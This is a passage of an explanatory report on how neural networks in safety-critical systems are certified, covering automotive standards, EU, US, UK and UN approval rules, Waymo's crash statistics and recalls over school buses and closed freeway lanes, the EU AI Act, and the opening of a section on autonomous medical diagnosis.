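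Service experience could fill part of the gap. EASA (2026) says authorities should ask about monitoring a system in use for changes in data, falling performance and unexpected behaviour. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would log 300,000 hours in about five weeks, enough to check a limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour if someone notices every failure. After monitoring several such functions, authorities would know whether networks that passed learning assurance fail as rarely as their developers predicted.

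## How are driverless cars and other products approved?

Aviation authorities will not yet accept a neural network in a function whose failure could kill people, but driverless taxis already rely on them. China and the United States together had about 8,000 of these taxis in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency figures in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Neither American nor European rules set a binding limit on how often the networks may fail. Companies follow technical standards and write an argument that the car is safe enough. In some countries, but not all, someone outside the company checks that argument before the car goes on the road.

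### What each standard adds

If a driverless car hits a pedestrian because of a broken camera or a memory error, the accident falls under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for harm caused by faults. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily a driver could still prevent the harm. These ratings give one of four levels, from A to D. A driverless car has no driver to prevent the harm, so failing to brake for a pedestrian normally gets level D. At that level, random hardware failures must cause the hazard less than once in 10⁸ hours, and software must follow the strictest development rules.

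But perhaps the camera worked, the code ran correctly, and the network gave a woman in a dark coat a score just below the detection threshold. This is the usual kind of failure for a neural network. ISO 21448 (2022) covers it under "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which means avoiding harm from a system that works as built. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles, also separates hazards that come from malfunctions from hazards without any system fault, and gives missed detections as an example of the latter.

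Under ISO 21448, developers look for triggering conditions, such as dusk combined with dark clothing. They improve the system or remove the condition from the ODD, then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They can work through known dangerous situations one by one, and they look for unknown ones through driving, simulation and search until they find few new ones.

A team can estimate statistically how often it will meet new triggering conditions. If it has driven a million miles and met 50 triggering conditions exactly once each, it can expect to meet new ones at a rate of about 50 per million miles, or one every 20,000 miles. The estimate assumes that someone recognised each condition when it occurred. The standard doesn't set an acceptable rate, so the developer has to justify one.

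ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies both standards to AI. It covers how to turn requirements for the car into requirements for the network, choose and check the data, test the trained model, and monitor it in use. Much of this resembles learning assurance in aviation, and here too the developer sets the acceptable error rate.

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, requires companies to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their product is safe. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that the case has to address, and it requires companies to keep checking the argument after release. For example, if a company claims in its safety case that the camera misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000, it has to measure the miss rate in service and revise the case if the rate is higher.

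### One branch of a safety case

A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones until each can rest on evidence. For pedestrian detection, developers might start with a limit for the whole car and work down:

1. The car causes at most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.
2. Undetected pedestrians account for at most a tenth of these deaths, or 10⁻⁸ per hour.
3. If one collision with an undetected pedestrian in ten is fatal, there may be at most one such collision in ten million hours.
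4. If the car has to brake for a pedestrian once every ten hours, it may miss at most one of these pedestrians in a million.

Nobody could show that a camera network alone is that good. Suppose the developers therefore add a separate lidar channel, and the car brakes if either channel detects someone. The branch then continues like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The developers know which conditions make pedestrians hard to detect | Crash records, recorded drives, expert analysis | Conditions that nobody has thought of |
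| The test data represent the ODD | Counts of images by weather, light and clothing | No method can confirm that nothing is missing |
| The camera network misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000 | 3,000 representative encounters without a miss | Holds only for the tested version |
| The lidar channel detects 999 in 1,000 of the people the camera misses | An argument that the sensors have different weaknesses | Causes that affect both |
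| The car brakes in time once either channel detects someone | Track tests, analysis of conventional code | Few |

The evidence is weakest for the claim about the lidar. To support it with 95% confidence, the developers would need to show that the lidar detected all of 3,000 pedestrians whom the camera missed. The camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000, so they would have to record three million encounters, which takes 30 million hours of driving. Testing the whole car against its limit of one collision in ten million hours would take just as long, so dividing the claim has made the argument clearer but hasn't reduced the amount of testing.

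Developers can collect misses faster by staging difficult scenes or finding them in old recordings. But these misses are not a random sample, so they show only that the lidar helps in the scenes the developers chose. In practice, this part of the case tends to rest on engineering judgement about the sensors.

A well-organised case can also hide how little data supports it. In *Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems*, Billeter, Brunner and colleagues propose 44 objectives for reliability and 156 ways of meeting them. They demonstrate two of the objectives on a network that detects construction vehicles. The data set has 12,963 images but only 456 mobile cranes, and the team set aside 5% of the data for testing, or about 23 cranes. Even if the network found all of them, this would show only that it misses fewer than about 12% of cranes. Under the scheme, the applicant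 chooses and justifies the target, so an assessor has to notice such gaps.

### Who checks before the car is on the road?

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a car before sale. If a car has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer has to recall it, and the road-safety regulator NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. The law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), notes that there is no federal regulation for automated driving systems yet, and that federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. Such a standard is hard to write for a neural network. A test with ten dummies is objective, but a car that misses one pedestrian in 100 would pass it about nine times out of ten.

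A bill introduced in Congress in February 2026 would expand NHTSA's authority and replace the states' separate rules. NHTSA is also preparing updated voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

California requires separate permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them. Its Public Utilities Commission decides who may carry passengers. The state can intervene quickly because it can suspend a permit without first proving a defect in the design. In October 2023, the department suspended the driverless permits of the taxi company Cruise, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

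The EU requires an authority to approve each type of vehicle in advance. Under Regulation 2022/1426, the authority audits how the manufacturer manages safety, assesses its safety argument, and verifies it through spot checks and tests. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

Some of the requirements are very specific. At up to 60 km/h, the car must not hit a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking speed. If the pedestrian was hidden, the car must at least reduce its speed at impact by 20 km/h. For people who step into the car's lane, the European Commission gives minimum times to collision above which the car must avoid them. The published values follow from

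t = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the speed, β the braking rate of 6 m/s², ρ a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and τ the 0.3 seconds that the brakes take to reach full force. At 50 km/h, this gives 1.41 seconds, or about 20 metres. The car has to achieve this in any weather in its ODD, provided the person was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

These rules set how well the car must react, but not how often it may fail to see the person. The only figure that comes close is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which is in a footnote. The Commission describes it as an "indicative" criterion, based on accidents with cars, trucks and buses, that manufacturers could consider for market introduction. People sometimes quote it as the EU's safety limit, but manufacturers may use other metrics if they can show that the risk is not unreasonable.

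The US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at an average of 25 miles per hour, so the EU figure is somewhat stricter, although European roads are different. Supporting the EU figure by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), driverless types approved under the EU's small-series scheme may have no more than 1,500 registrations a year. If 1,500 cars each ran for twelve hours a day, they would take about four and a half years to reach 30 million hours. Manufacturers therefore cannot establish the figure by driving before they enter the market.

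In March 2026, the Commission lifted the limit of 1,500 only for cars that park themselves. These cars may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people and obstacles in their path. This requirement is easier to impose at low speed because a car can stop within a few metres.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires authorisation in advance. The government must write safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and road safety in Great Britain improves overall. In 2025, the government said it aimed to put the act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

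### The UN's global rules

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless cars. It held two votes because countries belong to different treaties. Members of a 1958 agreement, including the EU states, the UK and Japan, accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. The law firm Sidley says the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own law.

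The version with mutual recognition, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. With 62 members, blocking it would take 13 objections by the end of January 2027.

The rules require a safety case, an audited system for managing safety, credible tests and simulations, data recording, and monitoring after release. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group says the rules rely on these measures more than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The requirements on driving are general, for example that the car's behaviour must not cause a collision. The rules set no numerical limit on failures.

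This makes the rules suitable for many designs, but the result depends on how good the assessors are. Two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the lidar argument is strong enough, and under the 1958 agreement the more lenient authority's approval would count in both countries. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) welcomes the rules but calls them a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

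### How safe does the car have to be?

Regulators can require a driverless car to stay below an absolute rate of harm, to crash less often than human drivers do on average, or to drive as well as a careful and competent driver. The EU uses all three standards. Its regulation defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable service. The EU also tells manufacturers to take account of data on "competently and carefully driven" vehicles, and gives an absolute rate of harm, 10⁻⁷, in the footnote.

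An absolute rate is the clearest of these, but it is extremely hard to verify. The human average is easier to measure because countries count crashes. However, that average includes drunk, exhausted and speeding drivers, so a driverless car that only matched it would be less safe than a careful human driver.

The UN rules require a driverless system to match or exceed a competent and careful human driver, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. Nobody keeps statistics on how often such drivers crash. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises guidance proposed by the British government, under which manufacturers would explain how they apply this standard. They could compare the car with a model of a reference driver or define careful behaviour.

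An older UN regulation on automated lane keeping contains a model of this kind, in which the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. A computer can easily react faster. But the model driver always sees the other car, so comparing reaction times leaves out the failure that matters most for a network, which is not detecting something at all. Real careful drivers do overlook people, though probably seldom someone in plain view at noon. No current network could be shown to meet the standard if it means that the car must never make a mistake that a careful driver wouldn't. If it means that such mistakes must be rare enough, someone still has to set the acceptable rate.

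### Koopman's case against the average

Koopman's *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) argues that having fewer crashes than human drivers is necessary but not enough. One of his objections is that total deaths can fall while deaths in one group rise. Suppose human drivers on some roads kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians, and driverless cars on the same roads would kill 40 of each. Total deaths fall by a fifth, but twice as many pedestrians die, and they never agreed to the exchange. A neural network could easily cause such a shift, because its errors concentrate in particular groups and conditions.

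He also objects that companies can use a good average to excuse not fixing known defects. If a company learns that its cars fail to stop for road workers in reflective clothing, it should fix that no matter how many other crashes the cars prevent. The law already treats human drivers this way. Twenty years without an accident doesn't excuse a driver who runs a red light and kills someone. Recalls follow the same principle, and Waymo has recalled its software several times despite reporting low crash rates.

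His third argument is that a company can't know before release that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Until the cars have driven the billions of miles that RAND calculated would be needed, the claim that they are safer is partly a forecast.

The main reply is that people also die because of delay, though these deaths are harder to see. About 33,000 people died on US roads in 2013. If driverless cars had driven a tenth of the miles and been 20% safer than human drivers, about 660 fewer people would have died that year. In the RAND report *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled many possible futures to compare releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Releasing them early saved more lives in nearly all of these futures, and in some it saved over half a million more over several decades.

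That result depends largely on the assumptions that the cars will spread widely and that they will improve faster the more they drive. In the short term, waiting leads to far fewer deaths. At the human rate, a fleet of 3,000 taxis driving 660 million miles a year would be expected to kill about seven people, so a 20% improvement would save one or two lives a year. Delaying release by some months to fix a known defect would therefore lead to few additional deaths at that stage, unless it also delayed the cars' later spread and improvement. The calculation also assumes that the cars are safer than human drivers, which is still uncertain at release.

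A strict ban on shifting any risk would be hard to defend, though. Early airbags killed nearly 300 people in the United States, many of them children, by inflating too forcefully in minor crashes, but they saved many thousands of others. Regulators kept airbags, warned parents to put children in the back, and changed the rules so that manufacturers could make the bags gentler. The same approach to driverless cars would mean allowing a fleet with good evidence of a lower overall rate of harm, counting harm separately for pedestrians, cyclists and other groups, and requiring the company to fix any pattern of harm as soon as it appears. This approach is compatible with Koopman's objections, which rule out using the average as the only test.

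### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act covers many other products. It classes an AI system as high-risk if, for example, the system is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under certain EU laws. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, such a system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout its life. Its instructions must include its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance by having a backup. Systems that keep learning need safeguards to prevent their earlier outputs from distorting their later ones.

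The act doesn't define the appropriate level, but it calls for the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. Declaring accuracy gives buyers a figure they can check, but a single figure can be correct and still be misleading. The developer of the chest X-ray network described earlier could have declared its overall score without revealing how much worse it did on patients without a chest drain.

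Article 15 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft. The EU intends to write corresponding requirements into the laws for each of those industries. An amendment published on EUR-Lex, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery into the same group. Article 15 still applies directly to medical devices.

The same amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the act itself, such as certain biometric systems, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If a company has sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This could lead to disputes about neural networks, because retraining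 can change every weight without changing the documented design.

### AI in other safety functions

For factory machines and process plants, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, is less restrictive and sorts uses of AI by two questions.

One is what the AI does. It may carry out a safety function itself, help engineers develop one, or do another job that could interfere with safety. The other is how well existing methods can deal with the technology:

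- **Class I:** existing functional safety standards are enough.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can name the properties the system needs and find other methods to show that it has them.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods is sufficient.

A small network with a few meaningful inputs, like those in ACAS Xu, could plausibly belong to one of the first two classes. A pedestrian detector is harder to classify. Its developers can name the property it needs, but whether they can show that it has that property depends on the required failure rate. They have usable methods for a limit of one miss in 1,000 but not for one in a million.

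The report only gives information and guidance, so a manufacturer can't certify a product against it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to make such certification possible, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and worked examples.

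## What does the record of driverless cars show?

Driverless taxis have now driven enough miles that we can check some of the arguments about reliability against real crashes. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. But the cars have also repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, and they kept doing both after Waymo had installed a fix for each.

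### Three serious crashes in 271 million miles

Waymo gives its advantage in serious crashes as 94.8%, or 55 fewer crashes. If 55 is 94.8% of what human drivers would have had, they would have had about 58, and Waymo had 3. The figures for individual cities lead to the same count:

| Area | Million miles | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 |
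| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 33 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Total | 271.3 | 58 | 3 |

The count includes crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo also publishes the federal case number of every crash it counts, so others can check the list.

Chance could easily have made the number of serious crashes two or six instead of three. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's true average over this distance is 0.6 to 8.8 serious crashes, or 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. At an average of 0.6, there would be a 2.5% chance of three or more crashes, and at 8.8, a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. The human benchmark is 0.21 per million miles, so even the upper end of the interval is less than a sixth of the human rate. Results from a single city can be much weaker evidence. In Atlanta, a fleet only as good as human drivers would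 have had a 15% chance of driving the same 8.6 million miles without a serious crash, so the 100% reduction Waymo advertises there could be due to chance.

At 25 miles per hour, the speed RAND assumed for its test fleet, 271.3 million miles take about 10.9 million hours. That gives these rates:

| | Serious crashes per hour |
|---|---|
| Waymo, best estimate | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Waymo, 95% interval | 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
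| Human benchmark | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Taxis in city traffic may well be slower, and at 15 miles per hour all these rates would be 40% lower. Waymo's rate is not far from the 10⁻⁷ per hour that aviation regulators permit for hazardous failures. But regulators apply that limit to each kind of failure separately, while Waymo's figure covers all serious crashes, whoever caused them.

The record supports much weaker conclusions about deaths. Waymo counts fatal crashes as serious crashes but doesn't report them separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. If all three crashes were fatal, Waymo's rate would be 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about the same as the national death rate for human drivers. If none were, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million miles without a death that RAND calculated.

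It is also too early to say whether the cars are getting safer. The figures in Waymo (2026), a company update on the first 220 million miles, again imply three serious crashes, compared with 50 expected for human drivers. The last 50 million of those miles therefore seem to have added none, where human drivers would have had about eight. That is a good result, but at Waymo's earlier crash rate it would happen by chance about half the time.

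### What would human drivers have done?

Waymo's own crashes are relatively easy to count, because federal rules require it to report even minor ones. It is harder to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed on the same streets. Waymo does this in four steps:

1. It takes police crash records for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It divides the number of vehicles in those crashes by the miles that such vehicles drove.
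3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.
4. For crashes with any injury, it adds an allowance for crashes that nobody reported to the police.

The second step counts the vehicles in crashes instead of the crashes themselves, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's crash rate is calculated like each driver's, from its own miles. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with the number of human crashes per mile would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

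The third step matters because the benchmark for serious crashes is four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because it has only yearly averages for human mileage.

The fourth step makes Waymo look better because it raises the human crash count to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported. With this adjustment, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes. Waymo had about 183, which is 82% fewer. Without the adjustment, human drivers would have had about 700, and the reduction would be 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human count for serious injuries, so if police records miss some of these, the 95% figure understates its advantage.

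Waymo's cars also sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. That can't explain much of the difference, because crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle also fell by 82%. The serious-crash count could still rise, since Waymo relies on police reports to confirm serious injuries and lists a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to about 90%. Waymo would be no safer than human drivers on this measure only if the benchmark were more than six times too high, and none of these problems could cause an error near that size.

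### Who gets hurt?

Waymo also sorts the injury crashes by type. The most common types are:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hits the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Two vehicles in a sideways (lateral) crash | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Secondary crash, following an earlier one | 55 | 23 |
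| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

At least for injuries, pedestrians are among the groups that have benefited the most. Koopman objected to averages because total harm could fall while pedestrians suffered more, which hasn't happened here. One of the pedestrian crashes since January was probably the one NHTSA is investigating in Santa Monica, where a child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. The child had minor injuries.

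Rear-end crashes have fallen least and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In some of them, another driver ran into a Waymo. The counts don't show how many of these began with the Waymo braking for something that wasn't there, which would be a software failure even if the law blamed the driver behind.

### What outsiders have found

Most of this analysis comes from Waymo, which benefits from it. Its researchers have published their methods in a peer-reviewed journal. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, said in Waymo's June update that the company now drives enough to compare crash rates directly, and that she found the consistency between cities reassuring. Waymo chose to print her comments, so they are weaker evidence than an independent study would be.

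The insurer Swiss Re instead used claims made by other people against the driver or operator, which depend partly on who was at fault. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage than human drivers, and 92% fewer for injuries. Waymo's cars are newer than most, but the reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Swiss Re did this work with Waymo, so it is not fully independent either, but it makes it unlikely that the police records or the age of the cars explain the result.

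All these figures combine many versions of the software. If a version stays in use for six weeks and the fleet drives four million miles a week, that version covers 24 million miles. Human drivers would have about five serious crashes over that distance. If Waymo had none, the 95% upper confidence limit on its serious crash rate would be 0.125 per million miles, only about 40% below the human rate. The evidence for the 95% reduction is therefore much weaker for the version on the road today than for Waymo's cars over several years.

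### Past the school bus

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and swings out its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a bus while students were getting off. The agency noted that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week and concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before.

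Waymo explained why its cars sometimes drove on after stopping for a school bus in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to describe a defect. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With this method, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way.

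The feature had not caused this harm before the update. Two parts that each work correctly can be dangerous in combination, so this kind of fault is hard to find by testing each part separately. Waymo noticed the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a bus. It installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

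Waymo's cars kept passing school buses illegally after the company wrote on 5 November that updates had solved the problem. In a letter that NHTSA released, Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's message. Some of those five cars may not have had the fix yet. In one case, a student was still in the road. The authorities in Texas asked Waymo to suspend service near schools, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused because it considered its fixes sufficient. By January, the district's count had reached 24, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

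At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, on a dry street in clear daylight, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin before any other vehicle did. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

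In this case the software was cautious and the human backup made the mistake, even though the car had stopped and the backup had time to look. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers evidently break this rule too. Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do so before deciding on the recall, but the recall report gives no figures.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether an earlier software fix for school bus violations had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Opening a query does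 not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

### Into closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures followed a similar course, with more attempts to fix them. Waymo described the first ones in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars notice and respond to closures better. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

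These failures happened inside the cars' operating limits, because cars routinely encounter closed lanes on freeways, even though they shouldn't drive in them. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car if it might be in one.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released another update on 6 November. Three days later, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another Waymo tried to overtake police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

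California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department called the cars' freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment. Waymo stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country too.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, from which Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. There is no permanent fix yet, so the cars are to stay off freeways for now. The second concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Waymo said this recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer until something briefly blocked its view of the officer (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes,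 Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Waymo had installed a fix for this problem by 6 November.

### Was the neural network to blame?

A driverless car has to recognise what is around it, predict what other road users will do and choose its own path. Neural networks commonly do the first two jobs and increasingly help with the third. Waymo's recall reports describe how the cars behaved but not which parts were networks, so the cause of that behaviour is only partly known.

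In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane they couldn't safely cross.

| Failure | Did the car recognise the situation? | Cause, as far as known |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Yes, it slowed or stopped | New predictions triggered a feature meant to keep buses moving |
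| School bus in Austin, January 2026 | It was unsure and asked | A remote worker gave the wrong answer |
| Flooded lanes, recall of May 2026 | Yes | The car slowed but didn't stop |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | No | The car missed the closure signs |
| Coned-off lanes near San Francisco, May 2026 | Not always | The car missed the construction zone, gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both |
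| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Apparently not always | Poor recognition of closed lanes and failure to avoid them |
| Hand signals, recall of November 2026 | At first | Something blocked the view of the officer |

(The wording for October and November follows a recall document that Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes.)

Only some of these cases involved missed objects, the failure this report has mostly used as its example. In others, the car recognised the situation and did the wrong thing. A more accurate detector would not have stopped the cars from passing the school buses, but a better test of the complete software might have, if someone had thought to include a bus that stands still for a long time with its lights flashing.

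Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo handled the floods, the school buses and the construction zones in the same way. Each time, he writes, it kept operating after a quick fix, more incidents followed, and a recall came only after prominent news stories. He asks whether the fixes are so hard to get right because Waymo has moved towards end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained system handles the whole task from sensor data to steering. That would fit the case of the Go program KataGo, where extra training examples did not remove the weakness. But Koopman only raises the possibility, and the fault Waymo described in its school-bus software doesn't need that explanation. He published his broader criticism after the June recall, and it has held up well, since the next freeway fix also failed.

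It is also hard to tell quickly whether such a fix has worked. From 1 October to 9 November, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times in roughly 23 million miles, or about once every two million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fix had cut this rate to a tenth, the fleet would have to drive about 63 million miles in the same mix of conditions without another incident, which would take nearly four months. Track tests are quicker, but they cover only the arrangements of cones and signs that developers think of.

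### How both records can be true

The crash rate measures harm that has already happened, so it doesn't include the 24 cars in Austin that passed a school bus without hitting anyone. These failures had so far caused almost no harm.

Trips into closed freeway lanes could still be dangerous. If one in a hundred seriously injured a road worker, the 11 incidents in October and November would be expected to cause 0.11 serious injuries, and there would be a 90% chance of seeing none. Over the long run, such crashes would add about 0.005 per million miles to Waymo's serious-crash rate of 0.011. That would raise the rate by more than 40%, but it would still be 93% lower than the rate for human drivers, instead of 95% lower. The published comparison wouldn't show this change, because it leaves out freeways.

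Driverless cars can have an excellent average safety record while one group of people faces a serious new risk. Failures also cluster, because all the cars run much the same software. Seven cars entered closed lanes near San Francisco on the same day in May, and three did so together in November.

The crash record still matters despite this risk, which nobody can yet measure. Human drivers would have caused about 55 more serious crashes over the same distance, which is a large amount of actual harm. Waymo's record is strong evidence that, on surface streets, a complete system built around neural networks can be much safer than the average driver. That system includes lidar, radar, detailed maps and remote workers, so the record doesn't show that any network in it is reliable by itself. The record also doesn't rule out systematic faults, and the incidents prove that the system has had several.

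The two records support different decisions. If people drove the same trips themselves, taking all the cars off the road because of the school bus incidents would probably lead to more injuries. But leaving the cars on freeways because of their low crash rate would have exposed road crews to a known fault. California's order banned only the kind of driving in which that fault occurred.

### Tesla and Baidu

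Waymo's results don't automatically apply to other companies, whose cars have different sensors, software and safety procedures. Tesla's robotaxis, for example, rely on cameras and have no lidar. When Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, an employee supervised from inside each car, so those trips were not rider-only. Its robotaxis had driven less than a million miles by the end of that year. Human drivers would average fewer than 0.2 serious crashes over that distance, based on Waymo's benchmark for Austin, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence of safety. Tesla would need about 18 million rider-only miles there without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse than human drivers.

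The Chinese company Baidu runs a much larger driverless service, Apollo Go. In late 2025, it reported one airbag deployment for about every ten million kilometres, or 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.05 counting only airbags in its own cars, and 0.29 counting airbags in any vehicle involved. Baidu therefore looks about three times worse than Waymo or almost twice as good, depending on which airbags it counted. Traffic in Chinese cities is also different, so a fair comparison would need a local human benchmark like the one Waymo built from police records.

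## What do medical trials and approvals show?

Medical researchers can randomly assign patients to doctors who use a network or doctors who don't, then compare what happens in each group. Judging Waymo's crash record, by contrast, requires estimating how human drivers would have done on the same streets.

The medical counterpart of an operational design domain is a device's intended use, which states what the device is for and which patients it can be used on. Regulators accept far higher error rates in medicine than in transport, so a trial with a few hundred patients can check them directly.

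### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Doctors can treat the damage if they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. With a system called IDx-DR, staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and software decides within seconds whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. No doctor has to look at the pictures. Most of the software's parts are neural networks that look for signs of damage such as bleeding.

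The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, the first time it had allowed an AI system to make a diagnosis by itself in any field of medicine. The system is intended for people aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinal disease. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that led to this decision. The manufacturer paid for the trial, but an outside contractor kept the software locked so that nobody could adjust it during the study.

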